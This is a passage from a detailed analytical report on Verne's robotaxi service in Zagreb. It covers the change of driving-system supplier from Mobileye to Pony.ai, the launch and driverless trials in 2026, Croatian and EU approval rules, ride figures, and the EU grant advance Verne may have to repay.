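All these explanations assume that Verne replaced Mobileye. Verne may instead have added Pony.ai so it could start early with a conventional car, and kept Mobileye for its own two-seater later. If so, Mobileye's failings would not be needed to explain the change in Zagreb.

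This fits The Next Web's description of the Arcfox as a bridging arrangement, and the public terms of the two partnerships allow it. In October Cindrić confirmed that work on the two-seater was continuing and that Verne still wanted it on the road at some point.

But this shows only that Verne has kept the car, not that Mobileye's system will drive it. Running two systems would also be expensive for a small operator, which would need separate maps, spare parts and safety evidence, and staff who could handle the faults of both. Every month of service gives Verne more experience with Gen-7, which makes a return to Mobileye less attractive.

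Cindrić's remark that driving systems will become alike can support either reading. If the systems are interchangeable, Verne has no strong reason to abandon Mobileye, or to keep a second supplier once the first one works. The two-seater has no date, so an agreement could also remain in place without either company doing any work under it.

A statement from either company would settle the question. Failing that, Mobileye could name Verne as an active customer for Mobileye Drive in a future investor report. The two-seater's type-approval application would also have to identify the car's driving system, although manufacturers don't usually publish these applications.

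## The Zagreb service since April 2026

The public in Zagreb could first book and pay for a robotaxi in Verne's app on 8 April 2026. According to Juurikas, the fleet had nine Arcfox cars. They ran daily from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. across about 90 square kilometres, including the wider city centre and the airport, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. Neither that release nor Tech.eu's *Verne launches Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026) gives the fare.

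The cars drove themselves with a trained operator on board. The companies wanted to remove the operators "as soon as possible", once regulators agreed and the service was safe and reliable enough, but set no date. Tech.eu also reported that Verne had begun talks about permits with 11 cities in the EU, Britain and the Middle East. In June 2024, Verne had announced agreements with 11 cities. If these are the same cities, the permit talks began nearly two years after the agreements.

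### Rides in Uber's app

The companies had promised that rides would "soon" be available through Uber too. Uber began offering them on 19 August, 19 weeks after the opening, which let Verne reach people who had never installed its own app. Passengers request an ordinary UberX or Comfort ride rather than choosing a robotaxi from a separate menu. If one of Verne's cars is available, the app offers it, with instructions for starting and ending the trip, according to Matanović (2026), *Zagrepčani od večeras kao prvi u Europi mogu naručiti autonomno taksi vozilo*, in the Croatian daily *Jutarnji list*.

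*Zagreb piše zgodovino, toda volan mora za zdaj ostati*, an article on the Slovenian site Siol, pointed out that Uber's customers would get the Arcfox with Pony.ai's system instead of Verne's two-seater. A licensed operator still sat at the wheel. Matanović expected the operators to stay until the service had settled in and the law allowed driverless rides. The partners mentioned driverless rides as a goal but gave no deadline.

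### The first rides without an operator

Three weeks later, on 10 September, Verne and Pony.ai began trials with no one in the driver's seat. The 22-kilometre route ran between the Buzin business district, where Verne has its offices, and Zagreb's airport, according to Matanović's *Zagrebom od danas voze taksiji bez ikoga za volanom* (2026). The only people in the car were invited passengers, according to Avto-magazin's *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem* (2026). The companies planned to extend the trials to the paid service's entire existing area over the following months.

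Verne's staff supervise these cars remotely. Matanović wrote that the driving system makes every decision and controls the car, while the operators only monitor it. According to Mrazović, each car is linked to an operations centre, so staff can communicate with it directly if something unexpected happens. This seems similar to Pony.ai's arrangement in China. Mrazović doesn't report how many cars one person watches. If each car has its own supervisor, Verne has only moved the operator's job to an office and saves very little on wages.

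In October Verne let reporters try the route. Vitas rode in the rain and found the driving faultless (*Pogledajte kako izgleda vožnja zagrebačkim ulicama u Verne taksiju bez vozača*, 2026). Mrazović had the same impression and noticed no sudden braking. The car wouldn't set off until all the doors were closed and the seat belt was fastened. Verne had limited the car, which can reach 130 km/h, to 80 km/h, so it avoided the city's bypass and took the slower road towards Velika Gorica.

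These two rides showed that the car could complete the trip in ordinary traffic, and the rain made the test slightly harder. But Verne chose the route and had been driving it without operators for a month, and two good rides are almost no evidence about failures that might happen once in thousands of hours.

The test car that Vitas calls a two-seater was an Arcfox, not the two-seater that Verne had designed. Verne had removed the front passenger seat to make room for legs and a large screen, but the car still had its steering wheel and pedals.

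Some of the claims to be first also need care. The companies called the September trial the first of its kind on public roads in Europe. This is plausible for taxis, but Tech.eu credits the French company EasyMile with an earlier driverless shuttle, a 12-seater used in places such as business parks and campuses. Pejković told Vitas that Verne was the first in the world to be actively testing "such a vehicle". Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and Pony.ai in China, but he may have meant this version of the Arcfox.

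### What Croatian law allowed

Nobody could order a driverless ride in either app, so the trials weren't a commercial service. There was also a legal obstacle, mostly local, to making them commercial.

Croatia had changed two national laws at the end of 2024. The first, the Road Transport Act (Narodne novine's *Zakon o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu*, 2018), has a separate category for "automated road passenger transport" in the consolidated version that applied from December 2024. The operator must be a company registered in Croatia and must use a fully automated vehicle within a predefined area. Passengers order and pay through an app that shows them the maximum price and planned route beforehand. The second law covered road safety, and Hrvatski sabor (2024), the Croatian parliament, published the bill that was to bring its rules into line with the new kind of transport.

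The Act treats ordinary taxis as a separate category. Verne's cars could probably run as ordinary taxis with a licensed operator at the wheel, which would explain how the company could charge fares from April. This is an inference from the Act's definitions, and Verne may have had some other permission.

Testing has its own rules. In June, the Croatian government sent parliament a bill under which the transport minister sets the procedure for testing passenger services with fully automated vehicles (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu*, 2026). The bill's explanatory notes are about ordinary taxis and don't list this among the changes, so the minister may already have had the power. Verne's trials presumably relied on a test permit of this sort, but press reports on them don't identify the permit or the authority that issued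 it.

A commercial service needs the local authority's approval, and the authority must first regulate how such vehicles may use its streets, according to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*. Zagreb hadn't done so when the trials began. By the summer, national law had recognised driverless taxis for more than a year and a half, but the city still hadn't made its own rules. The common explanation at the time, that the operators had to stay in the cars because the law wasn't ready, was therefore only partly right.

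On 3 December, tportal's *Zagreb mijenja pravila za Rimčeve robotaksije* (2026) reported that the city had proposed adding one article and one further point to its traffic regulations. The change would allow fully automated vehicles on any public road open to motor vehicles. The proposal doesn't list permitted streets or districts or limit the number of cars, and it would apply to every operator, not just Verne. tportal cites an earlier report in *Jutarnji list*, *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!*, in which Antunović (2026) called the change a precondition for commercial rides without an operator.

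The city still has to adopt the proposal and then approve the service. The proposal doesn't include a start date.

### More than 5,000 rides

In October, Mrazović said Verne had provided more than 5,000 rides since the opening, or about 27 a day. If the fleet had stayed at nine cars, each would have averaged three trips per 14-hour day. Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen averaged 23 trips each per day in February.

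The comparison is a little unfair to Zagreb. The service was new, the February figure for Shenzhen includes a holiday, and some of Verne's cars may have spent days in testing or repair. Verne may also have limited bookings on purpose. Even so, three rides a day could hardly pay for an operator in each car unless fares were far above those of a normal taxi. For now the service looks more like a paid trial than a self-supporting business. Removing the operators would help only if demand also grew or each car could take many more trips.

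Mrazović gives no figures for kilometres driven, interventions by the operators or incidents, and the number of rides can't replace them. For illustration, if the average ride was ten kilometres long, the cars would have driven about 50,000 kilometres with passengers, or roughly 1,600 hours at 32 km/h. Even with no serious mistakes in that time, Verne could be 95% confident only that such mistakes happen less than once in about 520 hours. The human driver in Weast's estimate causes a crash about once in 50,000 hours, so a system nearly a hundred times worse could still have a perfect record in Zagreb.

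The number of operator interventions would be the most useful figure, because crash statistics don't include the crashes that operators prevent by taking over in time. If Verne published how often operators intervened each month, and why, outsiders could at least see whether the system was improving. They would also have evidence for judging the decision to remove the operators in September.

### Promised and actual dates

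In October Pejković told Vitas that a commercial service without operators would be available in 2027. According to Mrazović, Verne first wants to extend the driverless routes to more than 100 kilometres across Zagreb, initially only for its own employees. The service should then open to everyone in the city in 2027, with a fleet of 30 cars. That would be about three times as many as at the opening, but far fewer than the "thousands" that the partners announced in March for the next few years.

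| Promise | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial service at the end of 2024 | July 2021 | No service in 2024 |
| Service in Zagreb in 2026, with Mobileye Drive in Verne's two-seater | 2024 | Opened on 8 April 2026 with Pony.ai's Gen-7 in the Arcfox and an operator on board |
| Rides in Uber's app "soon" | April 2026 | Available from 19 August 2026 |
| Driverless service "as soon as possible" | April 2026 | Trials from 10 September 2026; still not commercial in early December |
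| Driverless rides for the public | October 2026 | Planned for 2027 |

The service opened about 15 months after the date set in 2021, which Rimac had called a wish, but on time by the 2024 plan. That plan was for the two-seater, however, so Verne had in effect promised a driverless service for 2026. Passengers in April instead rode in another company's car with a person on board who could take over. Paid driverless rides will come in 2027 at the earliest, and Verne currently plans to start them in a car that still has a steering wheel.

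Switching to Pony.ai very probably let Verne keep its 2026 launch date, because Pony.ai's system came in a finished car that an operator could drive. With an operator on board, the quality of the driving system may have mattered less.

The system's maturity should matter more for the driverless rides. Verne and Pony.ai went from the first paid ride to the first ride without an operator in only five months. In the tests with Mobileye, which started in June 2024, the cars still always carried operators nine months later. This comparison favours Pony.ai, but only weakly. Pony.ai arrived with experience of driverless services in China, and Verne had by then spent nearly two years learning about Zagreb's streets. Pony.ai and Mobileye may also have been working towards different stages in those months.

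Pejković told Vitas that adapting Pony.ai's technology from Chinese cities to Zagreb had taken a while, but he didn't say how long. Every operator needs the city's approval to offer paid driverless rides, so Verne still has to wait for it despite changing supplier.

### Why a Mobileye launch can't be dated

There is no good way to estimate how much earlier or later the service would have opened if Verne had stayed with Mobileye, partly because it would have been a very different service.

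MOIA's rides in Hamburg suggest that Verne might have been able to run a Zagreb service in 2026 using Mobileye Drive in conventional cars with operators. It isn't known whether Verne ever asked for suitable cars, or when it could have had them.

The other is the service that Verne actually planned, with its own two-seater and no operator. Its date depended on a chain of approvals. Lovro Nobilo, Verne's regulatory expert, set them out while Mobileye was still the supplier, in a presentation that describes its system in some detail. Nobilo (2024), in *Regulatorna perspektiva implementacije potpuno automatiziranih vozila*, lists three:

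1. Type approval of the vehicle and the driving system, for which he counted about 70 regulations and 2,500 requirements.
2. National authorisation to drive on public roads within a defined area.
3. A passenger transport licence from the city or region.

In Germany, his main example, the authorities approve an area only for a vehicle that already has type approval, so a delay in type approval also delays approval of the area, however well the car drives. Nobilo saw an advantage in Mobileye being the first supplier of a driving system to get permission from Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, to drive on public roads. That permission would have helped with testing, but it doesn't approve a finished two-seater for passengers.

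Estimating a launch date would require knowing how often Mobileye Drive still made serious mistakes in Zagreb, how far approval of the complete car had progressed and what changes the authorities still wanted. None of this is public. Cindrić said in October that the rules for a car without a steering wheel didn't yet exist, which makes a 2026 launch of the two-seater very unlikely, whoever supplied the driving system. His remark doesn't help in choosing between 2027 and, say, 2030.

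The authorities might also have followed a different timetable if Verne had kept Mobileye's system. Zagreb's proposal came almost three months after Verne began its driverless trials. If a two-seater with Mobileye's system had been ready a year earlier, the city might have changed its rules a year earlier too, or officials might have taken longer over a car in which nobody could grab the wheel.

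## Verne's own two-seat car and the EU grant after the change

Verne still needs the city's permission to carry paying passengers in a driverless Arcfox. The two-seater is further from service, because Verne also has to get the car approved and then build it.

### Production at Lučko

Verne began building its factory on a 28,500-square-metre site at Lučko in February 2025 and planned to employ up to 400 people there. When the partnership with Pony.ai became public in March 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that the factory was due to open that year and that the two-seater was still in prototype testing. Two weeks later, it still expected production of the two-seater to begin in 2026. There appears to be no public report of a production car by early December, and Verne hasn't given a new date.

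It has also become less clear when the two-seater will enter service. In 2024, Verne planned to open the Zagreb service with it in 2026. The day after the April launch, Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reported that Verne would "eventually" deploy it. In September, Alvarez (2026), in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe*, listed it as a long-term plan. Some of this wording may be the journalists' own, so Cindrić's statement in October that work on the car was continuing is better evidence that Verne hasn't dropped it.

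In a video of a ride on 30 March, which Juurikas summarises, Pejković said that safety was the basis and that Verne could then "build the car we presented", with no steering wheel, a more beautiful interior and a bigger screen. The two-seater had been the centre of the plan in 2024, but he was now describing it as an upgrade to a working taxi service.

Verne has put some of the two-seater's features into the Arcfox. At launch, Verne accepted at most two passengers per ride, and in the driverless test cars a large display and extra storage have replaced the front passenger seat. The two-seater would still differ in having sliding doors and a smaller body. But Verne has less reason to run a factory if it can reproduce more of the two-seater's cabin in a car that BAIC already makes.

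The number of cars needed in Zagreb has also shrunk. In November 2023, a Croatian government report envisaged hundreds of robotaxis there by early 2026, according to N1's *Daily* (2023). SAFU also gave a figure of several hundred after the unveiling in 2024. By December 2025, Simmonds reported 100 for 2026. The service opened with nine, and Verne now plans 30 for 2027. It could buy 30 cars from BAIC, but a factory with 400 workers needs far larger orders.

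### Whose driving system the two-seater will carry

Verne hasn't disclosed which driving system its own car will use. The last system that Verne or Mobileye publicly named for the car was Mobileye Drive, in 2024. According to Mobileye, Johann Jungwirth, who runs its self-driving business, said that only "a system like Mobileye Drive" would make something like Verne's project possible. Neither company appears to have repeated or withdrawn the choice of Mobileye Drive since the Zagreb service opened with Pony.ai's technology.

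In its April statement, as Balkan Green Energy News reported it, Verne linked Pony.ai's system to the "initial commercial deployment" and mentioned the two-seater separately, without naming a supplier. In the video, Pejković praised Pony.ai's "good system" and said that, even better, they were "good partners". This makes Pony.ai a plausible supplier for the two-seater, but he was talking about the Arcfox.

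Verne's growing experience with Gen-7 is another reason to choose Pony.ai. By September the Zagreb fleet had driven more than 200,000 kilometres autonomously, according to Alvarez. But Verne may have good reasons to choose another supplier, such as price or an approval that Mobileye could obtain sooner.

### How the EU approves a driverless car

A manufacturer that wants to sell a car throughout the EU applies to the approval authority of one member state. The authority checks the car against common rules, usually with help from a specialist testing organisation. If it approves the car, the other member states have to accept its certificate.

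For a fully automated car, the authority also has to approve the driving system. Under European Commission rules adopted in 2022, the manufacturer has to define where and in what conditions the system can drive, analyse what could go wrong, and show that it can manage safety throughout the car's life. The authority examines this evidence and has the system tested. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must report safety problems. The evidence covers a particular driving system in a particular car, so Pony.ai's experience with the Arcfox would help with an application for the two-seater but couldn't replace it.

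The rules place fully automated cars under the EU's small-series approval route, which is meant for models that sell in low numbers. According to Popa, it is the only EU-wide route for such cars and is limited to 1,500 vehicles a year. The limit applies to each vehicle type, so the Arcfox and the two-seater would each have their own. Any other permission is valid only in the country that grants it.

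The limit restricts how fast a fleet can grow, not its final size. One model could reach 2,000 cars, roughly the number Uber and Pony.ai plan for Europe, in 16 months. A fleet of 5,000 would take more than three years. If other operators in the EU bought the same type of Arcfox, their cars would count towards the same limit of 1,500.

The limit of 1,500 cars a year is a distant problem for Verne's taxi service, since 30 cars are 2% of one year's allowance. It matters more for the factory. If Verne built 1,500 cars a year with 400 workers, it would make fewer than four cars per worker. The research costs that the Commission accepted for the grant were roughly €360 million to €400 million. Spread over five years of production at the limit, they come to about €50,000 per car, before materials and wages.

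Verne could make more cars for countries outside the EU. Britain is one of its two priority markets after Zagreb, along with Germany, and Verne has also signed agreements with cities in the Middle East. But in 2021 Rimac Group spoke of exporting tens of thousands of vehicles a year, and with a limit of 1,500, nearly all of them would have to go to countries outside the EU.

National permission is the alternative within the EU. Verne already relies on it in Zagreb, where Alvarez reports that the driverless trials run under Croatian rules for testing autonomous prototypes. In April, Verne was discussing permits with 11 cities and considering more than 30 others. It would have to apply again in each new country, which is probably worthwhile for a fleet of several hundred cars but much less so for 30.

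Changing suppliers doesn't avoid the limit, because the 2022 rules also cover cars that keep a driver's seat but can drive with that seat empty. The Arcfox would need the same approval to run driverless across the EU.

### The missing German approval

On 31 August 2026, Prime Minister Andrej Plenković said that, as far as he understood, the project had not received final type approval from the responsible German institution, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Verne spreman vratiti NPOO sredstva* (2026). He didn't name the institution, but it was presumably the KBA, Germany's motor transport authority. Applying there made sense because Germany was a priority market for Verne and the KBA had already dealt with Mobileye's technology.

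Plenković was describing a technical procedure second-hand, and it suited his government to place the problem outside Croatia. His remark doesn't show whether the authority had refused the car, was still examining it or was waiting for documents from Verne. It also doesn't show whether the difficulty was in the driving system or the rest of the car. Dnevnik.ba noted that Verne's written reply to Index, published the next day, mentioned neither the final approval nor Level 5. The omission only weakly supports Plenković's account, since a company under pressure over public money may leave out many things.

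Cindrić's explanation in October was that the rules for such a car didn't exist yet. This is hard to reconcile with the EU's small-series route, which is open to fully automated cars, or with Plenković's remark, which implies that an approval procedure was under way. Cindrić may have meant rules for making such cars in large numbers, or the local rules for using them in Zagreb. If Verne published its application and the authority's reply, outsiders could tell whether the company was waiting for new law or for approval under existing law.

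### The end of the grant project

The grant project ended on 30 August 2026. Some reports, including Malus (2026) in the business daily *Poslovni dnevnik*, give 31 August, possibly because that was the EU's final deadline for the whole recovery fund. Verne had 30 days from the project's end, until 29 September, to submit its final claim.

Verne said that the authorities had verified three results: the 60 prototypes, the tests and the Croatian legislation on autonomous driving. The legislation was the state's work, not Verne's. The 50,000 free ride vouchers, the accessible cars and the special infrastructure were still to be judged, as Glas Slavonije also reported.

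Verne didn't say how much progress it had made on any of the three. It had been building its first depot next to its headquarters in Buzin since 2024, so it may have finished part of the infrastructure. The cars are the most doubtful, because there is no sign that the factory had begun production.

Večernji list's *Rimac će morati vratiti više od 90 milijuna eura europskog novca* describes Verne's obligations as a Level 5 electric car, infrastructure connected to public transport, and software to run the system. This description follows the project's broad aims, whereas Verne listed the remaining targets. The difference could affect SAFU's evaluation, because a Level 4 car might meet the target for accessible vehicles, but if SAFU insists on Level 5, Verne has fallen far short.

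### The €89.7 million advance

SAFU paid Verne an advance of €89.7 million in July 2023, half of the maximum grant. To keep the money, Verne must spend money on the project and submit the costs, and SAFU sets the costs it accepts against the advance. By the end of September 2026, Verne had justified only €8.77 million in this way, leaving €80.93 million still to be justified.

The €8.77 million is probably a poor guide to how much Verne spent on the two-seater. If it is the grant's 45% to 50% share of the accepted costs, those costs were about €17.5 million to €19.5 million. Sixty prototypes and several years of engineering in two countries very likely cost more. Verne may therefore have submitted only a small part of its spending, or SAFU may not have accepted the rest.

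On 31 August, SAFU said it couldn't yet determine how much Verne would have to repay. If SAFU terminated the contract, Verne would have to return the money it had received. Depending on the circumstances, SAFU could instead make a financial correction, according to 24sata's *Safu se oglasio o robotaksijima*. Such a correction usually reduces a grant without cancelling it.

Verne responded the next day that it was ready to return all the money if the evaluation showed that it hadn't fully met its obligations. It still had until 29 September to justify the rest of the advance, as Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (2026) reported.

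It didn't use that opportunity. Verne submitted its final claim and report on the last day and asked for no costs. News organisations then described the consequences differently:

- HRT reported that afternoon that Verne would return the whole €89.7 million, according to SAFU's interpretation.
- Index, whose report Novi list linked to that evening, put the repayment at more than €80 million.
- Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* (2026), based on a report by Hina, said that SAFU still had to check what Verne had achieved and how much it might have to repay.

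Index's and HRT's figures differ by the €8.77 million already accepted. If SAFU lets that amount stand, Verne repays €80.93 million, which matches Index's figure. If SAFU rejects it too, Verne repays all €89.7 million, as HRT reported. Hina's version is the safest description of the procedure, because the decision was SAFU's and SAFU hadn't yet made it. But Verne claimed no further costs, so it seems unlikely to keep much more than €8.77 million.

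On 13 October Verne was still saying it would return the €89.7 million "if needed", according to tportal. By early December there appears to have been no public decision by SAFU and no public confirmation that Verne had repaid the money. Verne will very probably have to return most or all of the advance.

Croatia may not be able to use the money for something else. According to bne IntelliNews, Finance Minister Tomislav Ćorić was asked about redirecting it and said he was unsure how much room the recovery plan's 31 August deadline left. He also said he wasn't familiar with the project's details.

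### Private money

In its September statement, Verne put its private funding at more than €140 million. Uber's chief executive visited Verne around the end of that month, and in October Pejković gave a figure of more than €150 million. The difference may reflect new investment, or Verne may have rounded differently, since both figures are lower limits.

Based on the September figure, Verne had received a total of at least €230 million from private investors and the grant. Repaying the full advance would take up to 39% of that total. The advance equals almost two thirds of the €140 million.

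The financial harm from repaying the advance depends on how much of it Verne has spent. If most of the money is still in the bank, Verne loses little more than a cheap source of finance. Pejković said in October that the grant had gone only into the two-seater, which suggests that Verne had spent at least some of it. Verne would have to replace that part with private money, and investors in the next funding round might in effect be paying for past work.

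Fares can't fill the gap. Verne charged a promotional price of €1.99 per ride at launch. At that price, the roughly 5,000 rides up to October would have brought in about €10,000.

Losing the grant also makes the two-seater harder to finance. The case for the aid in 2023 was that the project would lose money without it and that private investors were holding back. Verne may have cut its costs since then by buying the driving system from another company and planning a slower start, but it would now need private investors to finance the car. They may be more willing to fund a taxi service that uses other companies' cars.

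### Did the change of supplier cause the shortfall?

The answer differs between the three goals that were open when the project ended.

| Remaining goal | What Verne still needed | Possible effect of changing supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible autonomous cars | An accessible design, production, approval and a working driving system | Could have delayed the approval and the driving system, but hardly the factory |
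| Special infrastructure | Finished depots and other facilities | Very little |
| 50,000 free ride vouchers | A service in which people with disabilities could use them | Probably helpful, since Pony.ai's system made an early opening possible |

The change could have seriously set back only the cars. The strongest argument that it did concerns the German approval. If Verne had applied with Mobileye Drive in the two-seater and then chosen another system, it would have had to redo much of the safety evidence. Even uncertainty about the supplier could have held up the application, because engineers can't finish the documents for a car whose driving system may change.

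But Verne was already late before then. Under the 2023 schedule that N1 reported, it was to complete the 60 prototypes in the first quarter of 2025 and have hundreds of robotaxis on the streets a year later. The prototypes passed their check only around the beginning of December 2025, about eight months late. If Verne had then needed the planned 12 months to reach regular service, it would have done so at the end of 2026, well after the grant period.

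The grant itself allowed less time between the prototypes and the accessible cars, only nine months. Nine months from early December is early September 2026, just after the project ended. Without delays, the project might have come very close to meeting the extended deadline, but the factory wasn't operating in March, so the work was already well behind that schedule.

The switch could explain the original delay only if Verne made it much earlier than the available evidence suggests. In the video of 30 March, Pejković said there had been a "big difference" in the four to five months since testing began in Zagreb. He must have meant Pony.ai's cars, because tests with Mobileye had begun in 2024. Pony.ai's tests therefore started around November 2025, about seven months after the original deadline for the prototypes. Croatia Week's *Zagreb set for robotaxi launch in 2026 as 60 prototypes tested*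 reported in late 2025 that tests of "autonomous driving systems" were under way, but didn't name a supplier.

Verne must have negotiated with Pony.ai before November, and the talks may have taken staff and attention away from the two-seater. Trouble with Mobileye Drive may also have already slowed the car and led Verne to turn to Pony.ai. In that case, the driving system would have partly caused the shortfall, but the change of supplier would be a consequence of the problem.

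The switch also doesn't explain why Verne would miss a Level 5 requirement, because Mobileye Drive and Pony.ai's Gen-7 are both Level 4 systems.

The missing cars are therefore the likelier cause. Verne had no production line in operation when it announced the deal with Pony.ai, and no supplier of driving systems could have provided one. A finished two-seater with Mobileye Drive would also have needed approval. The switch to Pony.ai may have added to the delay after November 2025, but showing that it decided the outcome would require evidence that the accessible cars were otherwise on schedule for 30 August. The German application could provide some of that evidence if it showed which driving system Verne had specified and when the work stopped.
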